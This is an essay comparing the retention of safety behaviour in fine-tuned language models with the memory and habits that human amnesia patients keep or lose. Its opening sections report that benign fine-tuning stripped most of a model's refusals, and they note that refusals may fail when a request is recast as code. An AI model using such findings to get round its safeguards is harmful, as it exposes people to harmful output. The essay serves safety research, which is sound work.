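# Which learned dispositions survive fine-tuning, and what amnesia suggests about them

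## What it means for a disposition to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies and researchers use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering questions about tax forms or writing in a house style. It can also change behaviour they didn't intend to change. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a standard set of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and it complied with 6.2% of them. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset, none of which contained harmful content or a refusal. When they repeated the test, the model complied with 75.4% of the requests.

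A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as refusing harmful requests. It survives fine-tuning if the model still acts that way after training on something else. The degree to which it survives is usually called retention. Llama refused 93.8% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 24.6% afterwards, so it retained roughly a quarter of the behaviour. Researchers mostly report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers rather than refuses.

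People with amnesia lose their memory of events but keep skills, habits and much of their personality. Some of what a person has learned is evidently harder to lose than the rest, and the same may be true of a model. Experiments are needed to find out whether fine-tuning easily removes a model's safety behaviour, persona and values, as amnesia removes memories of events, or whether they tend to persist, as skills and habits do.

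### How a model acquires its behaviour

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across very large text collections, which gives it most of its knowledge and its command of language. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. Midtraining continues the prediction task on selected documents. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one with more code, mathematics and instruction-like text. Post-training then teaches the model to act as an assistant, and this is where developers normally teach it to refuse.

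These stages use vastly different amounts of data. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, pretraining used about 22 trillion tokens for some models and midtraining about 1.9 trillion. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 330 billion. A hundred short Alpaca examples contain perhaps ten thousand tokens.

Every stage changes the same thing, the weights: billions of numbers that turn an input text into probabilities for the next token. The training program measures how badly the model predicted the wanted text (the loss) and works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced that loss. Then it moves each weight a small step in the better direction:

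θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Each step is one weight update, and the run that removed most of Llama's refusals consisted of 25 updates.

The fine-tuning loss covers only the current examples, so nothing in it protects earlier learning. The weights that help a model decline one request also help it answer another. An update that improves its answers about cooking can therefore change its answer to a question about weapons, and the loss would not measure that change.

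In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. It pairs a large grid of weights, W, with two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds 16.8 million weights, while thin grids 32 wide hold about 262,000 in total, or 1.6% as many, so LoRA needs fewer resources to train. It also limits the kinds of change that training can make, and removing the added weights restores the original model.

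Post-training methods differ in where the loss comes from. In supervised fine-tuning somebody supplies the answer. The loss is

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the supplied answer y after the request x, and E is the average over the dataset. To teach refusal this way, developers pair harmful requests with refusals.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used version, compares how much the probability of each answer has changed since this stage of training began, and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

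In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, gives a typical recipe. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 prompts, an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes answers that beat the average for their prompt more likely. A small penalty discourages drift from the model's earlier behaviour. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the kind Guo and colleagues ran, has no such penalty.

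### Refusals, personas and values

"Safety" refers loosely to several things that a model might lose separately. One is refusal, a pattern of giving one kind of answer to one kind of request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training teaches a model to react to cues in the wording of the training requests. Some of those cues have nothing to do with harm, so the model also refuses innocent requests that contain them. If this is right, a high refusal rate on a test is weak evidence that the model has learned anything general about harm.

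A persona is the consistent set of traits, values and style that a model shows when it speaks as the assistant. It is present in every answer, including the vast majority where refusal isn't at issue. Fine-tuning a model to talk like a brisk salesman changes its persona and may or may not change which requests it refuses.

Values belong to the persona insofar as the model displays them in ordinary conversation. For safety, it matters more whether a value guides the model's choices in situations that training never covered. Suppose a model is doing a company's bookkeeping and finds an error in the company's favour that nobody has asked about. It has no request to refuse, and a courteous tone doesn't determine whether it reports the error. That depends on something more general, such as a tendency towards honesty that extends beyond the training examples.

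An attack success rate would miss much of what fine-tuning changes or leaves intact. After fine-tuning, a model could still refuse every request in a standard test while helping with a kind of harm that the test leaves out. It could also stop refusing but remain truthful. So a claim that fine-tuning "removes safety" should be checked against what the experimenters measured.

### What amnesia takes and what it leaves

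Psychologists divide long-term memory by how it is expressed. Declarative memory is what a person can state. It includes episodic memory, for events the person has lived through, and semantic memory, for facts such as the capital of France. Procedural memory shows only in performance, such as typing, riding a bicycle, or reaching for a light switch where it was in the old house. Neuroscientists often use the broader term nondeclarative memory, which includes skills, habits, conditioning and several other forms. Squire and Wixted (2011), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M*, call nondeclarative memory "dispositional" and point out that it is neither true nor false, unlike declarative memory, which can be either because it models the world.

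People also acquire the two kinds differently. Declarative learning is fast, and *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* notes that a single trial can be enough. People can then apply what they learned in circumstances quite unlike those in which they learned it. Habits form slowly, as repeated trial and error ties a response to a situation. According to *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions*, nondeclarative memories in general become active again in situations that resemble the one in which they were learned.

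Amnesia impairs declarative memory. In anterograde amnesia a person cannot form new memories, and in retrograde amnesia a person loses memories from before the injury. Many patients have both, including H.M., who could still learn a motor skill after his 1953 brain surgery for epilepsy. Retrograde amnesia often spares the oldest memories, though researchers dispute how general this is. Some patients appear to have lost memories equally from every period of their lives. Squire and Wixted suspect that many of these patients have damage beyond the medial temporal lobe, the region most closely linked to amnesia.

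A released language model has something like anterograde amnesia by design. Its weights stay fixed, and it keeps nothing from a finished conversation unless someone adds an external memory. Fine-tuning raises the retrograde question of what happens to earlier learning. The parallel with brain injury is loose even here, because a lesion destroys tissue, while fine-tuning keeps the whole network, changes its weights and teaches it something new.

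When damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call it a dissociation. A dissociation doesn't prove that the two abilities rely on separate machinery, because one may simply be easier to disrupt. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), recounts an example from the psychologist Karl Lashley's work on rats. Lesions to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever they were, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but lesions of up to 50% left the habit of a simpler maze intact. This difference is no reason to infer a special organ for complex mazes. In 1955, the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber therefore asked for a double dissociation, which requires a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the opposite pattern.

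By that standard, the Llama case is a single dissociation, and not a clean one, because the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. A double dissociation would also require training that damages a model's knowledge but leaves its refusals intact. Davies thinks even that would not prove that the two depend on separate components. It would support that conclusion only by inference to the best explanation, and work with artificial neural networks has added more competing explanations.

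### Two hypotheses and five observations

The comparison with amnesia suggests two hypotheses about safety behaviour. The episode hypothesis is that it resembles episodic memory, in that a model acquires it quickly and loses it easily. The habit hypothesis is that it resembles a habit, in that it forms slowly, lasts, and stays tied to the setting in which the model learned it. Both concern only how a model acquires a behaviour, loses it and applies it to new cases, and neither implies that the model remembers being trained. The correct hypothesis could differ between refusals, personas and values.

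The comparison with amnesia calls for caution because declarative memory and habit depend on different parts of the brain, whereas all the training methods described above adjust one set of weights by the same kind of step. Reinforcement learning resembles habit formation in its many trials and feedback, and training on a few hundred supervised examples is more like a single lesson. Although these procedures resemble kinds of human learning, their results may not.

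Five observations can separate the hypotheses.

| Observation | Episode hypothesis | Habit hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under unrelated training | Large, after little training | Small, or slow to build up |
| Speed of relearning | About the same as the first time | Much faster than the first time |
| Dependence on format | Low: the behaviour carries over to new wordings and tasks while it lasts | High: the behaviour fails when the setting changes |
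| Gap between what the model says and what it does | Small: stating the rule and following it go together | Often wide: the model can do one without the other |
| Age of the learning | Older learning lasts longer | Amount of practice counts for more than age |

A behaviour may resemble one kind of memory in one row and the other kind in another. For example, a behaviour that disappears after a few updates and also depends heavily on format would have the weaknesses of both kinds, which would be evidence against the comparison.

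Several of the measurements are easy to misread. A drop in refusals after unrelated training is hard to interpret without measuring how far other abilities dropped in the same run. Fast relearning is also ambiguous, because anything episode-like was quick to learn in the first place. The informative measure is savings, the psychologists' term for how much less training it takes to relearn something than to learn it the first time. Measuring savings requires a comparison model that never had the disposition. The format of the test also matters, both before and after fine-tuning, because a model that stops refusing in ordinary chat but still refuses in some other kind of task has not lost the disposition altogether.

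An experimenter can test for a gap between what a model says and what it does by asking whether a request is harmful and then, separately, making the request. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) makes the same distinction between recognising harm and refusing. But a model's statements about harm are also a product of training. They may show what information the model still has, or they may be another trained response that happened to last longer.

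Age is probably the hardest of the five to test. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest part of a model's training, so if dispositions from pretraining outlast those from post-training, either age or quantity could be the reason. Separating the two requires an experiment that teaches the same material in the same amount at different points in training.

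## Skills and habits that survive amnesia

The best-known evidence that amnesia spares some kinds of learning comes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. By 1953, when he was 27, epileptic seizures had left him unable to work, even on high doses of medication. The neurosurgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain in an experimental operation. This region, the medial temporal lobe, includes the hippocampus, which turned out to be essential for forming new memories of events and facts.

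### What H.M. lost

The operation reduced H.M.'s generalised convulsions from more than 50 a year to one every two or three years, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported in a 14-year follow-up, *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*. But he now forgot events almost as fast as they happened. He didn't recognise neighbours who had got to know him since the operation. After six months of weekdays spent mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames, he could not describe the job, the workplace or the route there.

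H.M.'s intelligence was unharmed. His IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 118 nine years after it, but he scored 64 on a memory scale taken at the same time as the later test. Milner and colleagues attributed the IQ improvement to fewer small seizures during testing. He could also retain information for as long as he attended to it. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes how he kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it, then forgot the whole event when his attention moved to something else.

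Milner and colleagues also compared H.M. with K.M., a patient who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. In a card-sorting test with changing rules, K.M. often kept using a rule after it had changed, but H.M. seldom did. In a memory test, each man saw 12 photographs of faces and had to pick them out of a set of 25 after 90 seconds. K.M. made one mistake, while H.M. did badly. This was the kind of double dissociation that Teuber, a co-author, had called for in 1955.

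H.M. did learn a few things about his surroundings with enough repetition. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow his family moved to after his operation, where he had walked from room to room thousands of times. He knew the neighbourhood only within two or three blocks of the house. When researchers drove him home from Boston in 1966 and asked for directions, he guided them to the street where he had lived before the operation.

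### Older memories and Ribot's law

H.M. could still recall his early school years and the jobs he had held in his late teens and early twenties, but his memory of the two years before his operation was vague. The French psychologist Théodule Ribot had described this pattern in 1881. According to Ribot's law, brain damage affects recent memories more than older ones. Older memories tend to come back first as patients recover.

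The usual explanation is consolidation, the gradual strengthening of a memory after learning. *The Hippocampus Remains Activated over the Long Term* (2012) distinguishes two kinds. Synaptic consolidation stabilises a new memory within the hippocampus and takes minutes or hours. System-level consolidation takes years, and is the kind that could explain Ribot's law. Connections form within the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, until it can support the memory without the hippocampus. The Society for Neuroscience (2020) credits the neuroscientist Larry Squire with the first evidence that human memories can keep becoming more resistant to disruption for years.

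*A Mathematical Model of Forgetting and Amnesia* expresses this account as a sum. The strength of a memory of age t is

r(t) = r₁(t) + r₂(t)

where r₁ is the contribution of the hippocampus and r₂ that of the neocortex. Destroying the hippocampus removes r₁ and leaves r₂. Suppose that a memory begins in the hippocampus with a strength of 1, fades there at a rate a₁, builds up a neocortical copy at a rate μ, and fades from the neocortex at a slower rate a₂. Then

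r₂(t) = μ (e^(−a₂t) − e^(−a₁t)) / (a₁ − a₂)

The memory's strength in the neocortex starts at zero, rises while the hippocampus is still supplying it, and then slowly declines. Take some made-up values, with a hippocampal decay rate a₁ of 1 per year, a neocortical decay rate a₂ of 0.05 and a transfer rate μ of 0.5. If the hippocampus is lost, a five-week-old memory loses 95% of its strength, a one-year-old memory 55% and a five-year-old memory less than 2%. The patient would remember an event from five years ago better than one from last month, which is the reverse of ordinary forgetting.

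H.M.'s memory loss fits this account less well than early reports suggested. Scoville and Milner first estimated that he had lost his memory of about three years before the operation. By 1984 Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, put the loss at 11 years. In his seventies, he could not describe a single event from a particular time and place, and even his childhood memories seemed more like facts he knew about himself. Some researchers concluded that detailed memories of events depend on the medial temporal lobe for as long as they last.

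Squire thinks the late tests of H.M.'s memory are a poor guide. Brain scans from 2002 and 2003 showed new damage that had probably appeared in the preceding decade. H.M. might also have remembered his youth well soon after the operation, then lost those memories because he could not refresh them. Two later patients with even more severe amnesia, E.P. and G.P., recalled events from their distant past as well as healthy people did.

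The dispute is partly about what remains of an old memory that survives amnesia. *The days we never forget* (2024) contrasts the standard account with multiple trace theory, which holds that vivid, specific memories always depend on the medial temporal lobe. Under this theory, old memories seem safer only because many have turned into general knowledge, as when someone knows they once broke an arm but can no longer picture the fall. Brain imaging gives the theory some support, since the hippocampus is still active when people retrieve old memories that have kept their detail. However, this activity doesn't prove that the memories would be lost without the hippocampus.

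*Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation* (Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues, 2024) examined how often published cases follow Ribot's law. An earlier analysis had found that patients scored about 48% as well as healthy people on material from the most recent decade and 73% on material from four or five decades back. But many of those patients had conditions that develop gradually, so they may never have formed the recent memories properly. Ketonis and colleagues therefore kept only patients whose amnesia had a clear starting point and excluded the years after onset.

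They also required patients to do better on older material in absolute terms, because the gap between patients and healthy people can narrow just because healthy people forget. In tests of recalling public events, for example, patients' scores fell by 0.03 for each further decade back, while healthy people's fell by 0.12. This result depended on some extreme scores for the oldest events, and without them patients did do better on older events. Overall, 68% of the data from tests covering successive decades did not fit Ribot's law, and neither did about 55% of the data on patients' own lives. The law held more often when the damage was to the hippocampus or temporal lobes, as the consolidation account predicts.

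Studies of mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking that sometimes comes before dementia, are also divided. *Episodic and Semantic Autobiographical Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment (MCI)*, a 2023 review, covers 13 studies that compared memories of events from different periods of life. Seven found that older memories held up better, three found no difference and three found the opposite. These studies are weaker evidence than the injury cases because the condition has no clear starting date.

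A memory's age is also hard to separate from how often it has been repeated. Ketonis and colleagues point out that people have usually encountered a famous face or a major news event many times, so tests of such material measure well-practised general knowledge more than memory of a single occasion. Evidence from the patients therefore cannot show whether age or amount of exposure would protect what a language model learned in pretraining.

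### Skills learned after the injury

Brenda Milner found that H.M. could learn a new motor skill after his operation, so the skill's age cannot have protected it. She asked him to trace a line between the two outlines of a five-pointed star while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. Most people find this hard because their hand keeps going the wrong way. H.M. strayed outside the lines about 30 times on his first attempt, but only five or six times on his tenth. He kept the improvement from one day to the next and made almost no errors on the third day, though he had no memory of having done the task before.

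*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) argues that people have concluded too much from H.M.'s improvement. He received spoken instructions each time he sat down to trace the star, and he understood and used them, so his improvement doesn't show that a complete skill can exist without factual knowledge. Practice made him better at carrying out the instructions, but he still needed them. This objection is fair, though it doesn't explain why he improved, since he also had instructions on the first day, when he traced the star less well.

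Researchers once thought that motor skills might be the only exception to amnesia. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Squire tested mirror reading, a skill that depends much more on perception. Their amnesic patients learned to read mirror-image words at the normal rate and kept the skill for at least three months. Cohen and Squire proposed that the brain handles "knowing how" and "knowing that" differently, and so introduced the distinction between procedural and declarative memory. Researchers later found that amnesia also spares conditioning and some kinds of emotional learning, among other things.

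Skills can last much longer than three months in people with amnesia. In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that H.M. still had the mirror-tracing skill after about a year. Other amnesic patients and people with Alzheimer's disease learned the skill and kept it overnight as well as healthy people did, despite poor memory of having practised.

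The longest follow-up was of a patient called Boswell, who had damage to the inner and outer parts of both temporal lobes and to the basal forebrain. His ability to learn new facts or events of any kind was among the worst on record. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues taught him rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a moving target. He learned it normally, and two years later he had retained it as well as healthy people had. All 28 amnesic patients in the wider study learned the task normally, including 15 with damage to the inner temporal lobes and 13 with damage to the basal forebrain.

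Corkin told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that motor skills "endure for decades", and gave the example of riding a bicycle. That is plausible, but the longest interval these experiments measured in an amnesic patient was two years. Tranel and colleagues tested how well the skill withstood the passage of time. They did not train Boswell on a conflicting movement and then check whether he could still do the first one, which would have been closer to fine-tuning. The results are good evidence that a skill can survive damage to other forms of memory, but much weaker evidence that it can survive new learning.

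### A habit without a memory of the training

Tracing a star is very different from the dispositions that matter in a language model, such as declining a request. The weather prediction task is somewhat closer, because it involves a judgement and hardly any movement. On each trial, the participant sees one, two or three of four tarot cards (14 possible combinations), predicts rain or sunshine in an imaginary city, and then learns whether the prediction was right.

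The cards predict the weather unreliably. In the version of the task that *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes, rain follows one card on 75% of trials, and sunshine follows another equally often. The other two cards each go with their more likely outcome only 57% of the time. Remembering a particular trial therefore helps little, because even the best rain card comes before sunshine one time in four. People do better by developing a sense of the odds over many trials, and they can do this without being able to state the odds.

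Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, gave a task of this kind to amnesic patients and to people with Parkinson's disease but no dementia. The amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered very little about the session, while those with Parkinson's disease remembered the session well but failed to learn the task. Parkinson's disease affects the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain and well away from the areas damaged in amnesia.

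This double dissociation is much stronger evidence than H.M.'s star tracing, because a difference in difficulty could not explain both patterns. Later studies found that people with Huntington's disease, which also damages the neostriatum, perform poorly too. However, the match between amnesic patients and healthy people is firmest for early practice. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* (2025) describes it as holding for at least the first 50 trials. Some researchers argue that a single memory system could produce such a pattern, so the double dissociation doesn't establish how many systems there are.

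Knowlton and colleagues concluded that the neostriatum, besides supporting movement, is important for acquiring "nonmotor dispositions and tendencies". Language models have dispositions in a similar sense. But the patients acquired a tendency to predict rain or sunshine when certain cards appeared, and supposing that honesty or caution works the same way goes beyond that result.

### Where habits fail

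Reber, Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Dissociable properties of memory systems*, taught a task like the weather task to eight amnesic patients and 16 healthy people. The two groups learned at the same rate, but the patients did worse on questions that required them to use their knowledge flexibly. Scores from the training task alone would not have shown this difference.

The clearest demonstration came from E.P. and G.P., whose amnesia followed encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Bayley, Frascino and Squire gave them a task that researchers had long used with monkeys. The participant sees two objects at a time and has to choose the one the experimenter has designated as correct. There are eight pairs, and the correct object in each never changes. Monkeys without a working medial temporal lobe can master the task over hundreds of trials. Healthy people usually memorise the answers,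 so the same high score can come from two different kinds of learning. An earlier study with H.M. and another severely amnesic patient had concluded that people with such damage could not learn the task at all.

E.P. and G.P. learned the task, but very slowly. E.P. went from 45% correct to 85% over 36 sessions, and G.P. from 55% to 92.5% over 28, where guessing would give 50%. At the start of each session, neither could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. Squire told Hopkin (2005), for the Nature News report *Humans learn without explicit thought*, that the patients were surprised by their own success. One of them asked how he was doing it.

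The experimenters then put all 16 objects on the table and asked each man to sort them into correct and incorrect ones. Healthy people who have learned the pairs do this easily. E.P. got nine of the 16 right (56.3%) and G.P. got 50%, so both were essentially guessing. When the experimenters went back to showing the objects in pairs, both did well again, so they still had the habit but could not use it to sort.

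E.P. and G.P. performed only slightly worse when the experimenters rearranged the pairs so that each correct object appeared beside an incorrect object from a different pair. They must therefore have learned something about the individual objects, rather than only eight fixed scenes with a response to each. But they could use this knowledge only when choosing between two objects, not when asked to classify the same objects.

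E.P. showed a similar limitation with verbal material. In another experiment, Bayley and Squire had him practise three-word sentences such as "venom caused fever" over several weeks. He slowly got better at supplying the last word when he saw the first two. When they replaced the verb with a synonym, as in "venom induced", he could no longer complete the sentence. He was also no more confident in his right answers than in his wrong ones. Somebody who had learned that venom caused fever would have coped with the change of verb, so E.P. had apparently acquired a habit of finishing a particular string of words.

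E.P.'s damage extended beyond the areas that matter most for new memories. Live Science's *Autopsy Shows Why Famous Patient Couldn't Remember* reports that he also had damage to the outer temporal lobe, which may explain some of his difficulty with the meanings of words. This damage could have made synonyms especially hard for him, but it is less likely to explain his failure on the sorting test, which used objects and which G.P. also failed.

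The amnesic patients whom Gabrieli and colleagues trained in mirror tracing did as well as healthy people when they moved on to a different pattern. Together with the results for rearranged pairs, this suggests that a spared skill or habit can often carry over to new material if the kind of task stays the same. It fails when the person has to use the learning for a different kind of task, such as sorting objects after practising only choices between them. The evidence for where this boundary lies is thin, since the most informative test involved just two patients.

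Squire told Hopkin that habit learning gives rise to our "preferences, dispositions, skills" and much else in how we deal with the world. If he is right, some of the most durable things a person learns may also be among the least flexible. Evidence that a learned behavior lasts is not evidence that it generalizes. Anyone who had tested E.P. only with pairs of objects would have wrongly concluded that he knew which eight were correct. Similarly, a language model's refusals could last in ordinary chat and still fail when the same request came as a piece of code to complete.

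## Personality, emotion and preference in people with amnesia

Amnesia's effect on traits such as honesty and caution is harder to measure than its effect on a habit of choosing between objects, because these traits show in many kinds of situation and develop over years, outside the laboratory. Psychologists have mostly used personality ratings and experiments on likes and dislikes, and few have studied moral judgement in amnesic patients.

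### How well patients know their own traits

*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) applies the distinction between episodic and semantic memory to what people know about their own traits. A person may remember times when she refused to give in (episodic), or simply know that she is stubborn (semantic).

Klein and Loftus had already tried to separate trait knowledge from memories of events in healthy people. They asked people whether a trait word described them, then asked them to recall an event involving that trait. Answering the first question did not make people any faster at the second than a control task did, which suggests that they had judged the trait without recalling events. But reaction times might not reveal a fleeting recollection. Someone with severe amnesia has no such recollections, so an amnesic patient's ratings are a cleaner test.

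In the usual procedure, the patient rates how well each adjective on a list describes them, and repeats the ratings days or weeks later. A relative rates the patient on the same list. If the patient's two sets of ratings match, the patient was not guessing. If both sets also match the relative's, they are probably based at least partly on how the patient behaves.

The psychologist Endel Tulving gave this test to K.C., whom a motorcycle accident had left unable to remember any event in his life. K.C.'s two sets of ratings showed 78% agreement, and his ratings showed 73% agreement with his mother's. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because he and his mother could agree on many adjectives simply by both describing him favourably. However, the accident had also changed K.C.'s personality. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective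 Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016), a review of such cases, points out that his ratings matched his mother's view of his personality after the accident, not before it. He had somehow learned what he had become like, although he could not remember anything he had done since the accident.

K.C.'s memory never came back, so nobody could compare how he rated himself with and without it. That comparison was possible for W.J., an 18-year-old student who hit her head in a fall early in her second term at college. Five days later she could not recall any events from the previous six or seven months, roughly her whole time there, though she knew which classes she had taken and the names of her friends. Klein and colleagues gave her 24 cue words and asked her to match each with a memory from the last six months. She produced none, while students with normal memory produced one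 for 96% of the words. Her memories of college returned within about a month.

W.J. rated how well 80 adjectives described her at college, once during her amnesia and once after it. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, compared with 0.78 for two women with normal memory. W.J.'s first ratings also correlated at 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for the comparison couples. She accepted 19 unflattering adjectives, such as "boring" and "undependable", and rejected eight flattering ones, so a tendency to flatter herself can't explain much of this agreement.

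She might still have been describing the person she remembered from high school. To check this, Klein and colleagues also had her rate her high-school self during the amnesia. Those ratings correlated 0.53 with her ratings of her college self after she recovered, compared with 0.74 for the college-self ratings she made while amnesic. She therefore seems to have known something, even while amnesic, about how she had changed at college. This is the weakest part of the case. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction, and would have fallen short on the more usual two-tailed test. Her boyfriend's ratings don't rule out the high-school explanation, because he had been with her for three and a half years and knew her high-school self too. Klein and colleagues accept that she may have drawn on older memories that the amnesia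 had spared.

### Knowing a trait and having it

Adjective ratings measure what patients know about their personality, and a patient can know it well even after it has changed. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes K.C. as polite and friendly but somewhat tranquil and reserved. By his own account and other people's, he had been a thrill-seeking extrovert before the accident. The accident destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides but also damaged many other areas, including the amygdala, which is important for emotion, so the change may be unrelated to his memory loss.

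Davidson and colleagues also studied D.A., whose amnesia followed encephalitis in 1993. He remained warm and gregarious, with a keen sense of humour. A third patient, H.C., probably suffered a lack of oxygen when she was a week old, and she never developed normal memory for events. At 23 she was cheerful, even-tempered and talkative, had finished high school and was engaged. Her case suggests that a stable personality does not require memories of the events that shaped it.

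These descriptions, though, are the impressions of researchers who knew the patients, not measurements. People can also keep their personality but have few chances to express it. All three patients had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about visiting neighbours, volunteering and attending community groups, meaning they never did these things. D.A., though gregarious, had made only one new close friend in the two decades since his illness.

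Some patients' knowledge of their own personalities is out of date. *Who Are You?* followed seven people with severe anterograde amnesia after damage to the medial temporal lobes, who repeatedly completed a standard personality questionnaire over a year. Their answers were stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The gap shrank when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the injury. The patients had apparently kept a fairly accurate picture of their earlier personalities, which had since changed somewhat. This is a reason for caution about language models' descriptions of their own trained traits.

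K.C. may have done better because his general knowledge was almost undamaged. According to *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, this let him learn new facts about himself even though he could not remember the events behind them. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who had largely lost the ability to learn new facts, described herself as she had been before she became ill.

Juskenaite and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some patients don't look up stored facts at all. A patient who is asked whether she is independent might imagine facing a problem, notice that her first impulse is to solve it herself, and answer yes. They call this introspective computation. It could explain the case of D.B., whose brain went without oxygen when his heart stopped and who then could not recall a single thing he had ever done. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive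 Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, found that his self-ratings correlated 0.69 across two sessions and 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him, although he had lost some general knowledge as well. His ratings of his daughter did not match her ratings of herself, as one would expect if the method works only for oneself.

If introspective computation is real, patients consult the disposition when they rate themselves, so an accurate self-rating is evidence that the disposition is still there. But nobody had tested this directly in amnesic patients when Juskenaite and colleagues proposed it. The idea also fits poorly with the seven patients whose self-image was out of date, unless they misjudged how their impulses would look to others.

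Losing old memories can also harm self-knowledge. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, studied S.G., who had lost memories from before his brain injury and was less certain than usual about his own traits. Most people remember adjectives better after judging whether the words describe themselves than after judging whether the words describe someone else, but S.G. showed no such advantage.

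### Likes and dislikes without recollection

Amnesic patients can also acquire new dislikes. In 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède reported hiding a pin in his palm before shaking an amnesic patient's hand. The next day the patient refused to shake hands with him, despite having no conscious memory of the pinprick. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) reviews this case and the more systematic studies that followed.

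In 1993 Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio tested Boswell, the patient who had kept the rotor pursuit skill for two years. He met three people working with the experimenters. One treated him well, one badly and one neutrally. After a week, he looked at photographs that paired one of these people with a stranger, and picked the person he would like best. He chose the one who had treated him well almost 80% of the time, and almost never chose the one who had treated him badly. He could not recall any of the three people, even with cues.

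Boswell's preference, like the object habits of E.P. and G.P., showed up in a choice between items, so we can't tell from it how he would have described these people or whether he would have trusted them with money. The result shows that a like or dislike can outlast any memory of its origin, at least for some days. Claparède's patient learned from a single pinprick, whereas habits form through slow repetition. Fast learning can therefore also survive amnesia, and a behaviour that a language model learns from a few examples need not resemble an episodic memory just because it was learned quickly.

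The Iowa Gambling Task is harder than these experiments, in which each person was simply good or bad. Participants win or lose money by drawing cards from four decks. Two decks give large wins but lose money in the long run, while the other two give smaller wins but make money overall. Healthy people gradually move to the better decks. Researchers once thought that healthy people did so before they knew why, but later studies found that most can say which decks they like after about 20 cards and can correctly identify the good ones by about 50. Their success is therefore weak evidence for learning without awareness, and amnesic patients are more informative.

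S.L., who had profound amnesia after a stroke, played the game once a week for three weeks. He did about as well as healthy people in two sessions and much better than they did in the other, even though the experimenters changed which decks paid off from one session to the next. He remembered nothing of the earlier sessions and did not recognise the examiner.

S.L.'s result is unusual. Turnbull and colleagues cite two other studies of amnesic patients, in which only two of 16 patients learned the task. Nine of 11 performed at chance in one study, and none of five came to prefer the better decks in the other. Perhaps most amnesic patients can learn that a person is pleasant but not that an attractive deck loses money in the long run, which requires combining wins and losses over many cards. S.L. shows that some people can do this without remembering the game, but his case is a poor guide to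 what amnesia usually leaves intact.

Moods can also outlast the memory of their cause. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010, *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*) showed sad and happy film clips to five patients with damage to the hippocampus. Five to ten minutes after the clips, the patients took a memory test. Healthy people remembered about 30 details, according to Medical Xpress (2010), and one patient remembered none. Yet all five patients still reported feeling the emotion on a questionnaire about half an hour after the clips. Scientific American's *Happy or sad emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* reports that their happiness lasted about as long as other people's, but their sadness lasted longer.

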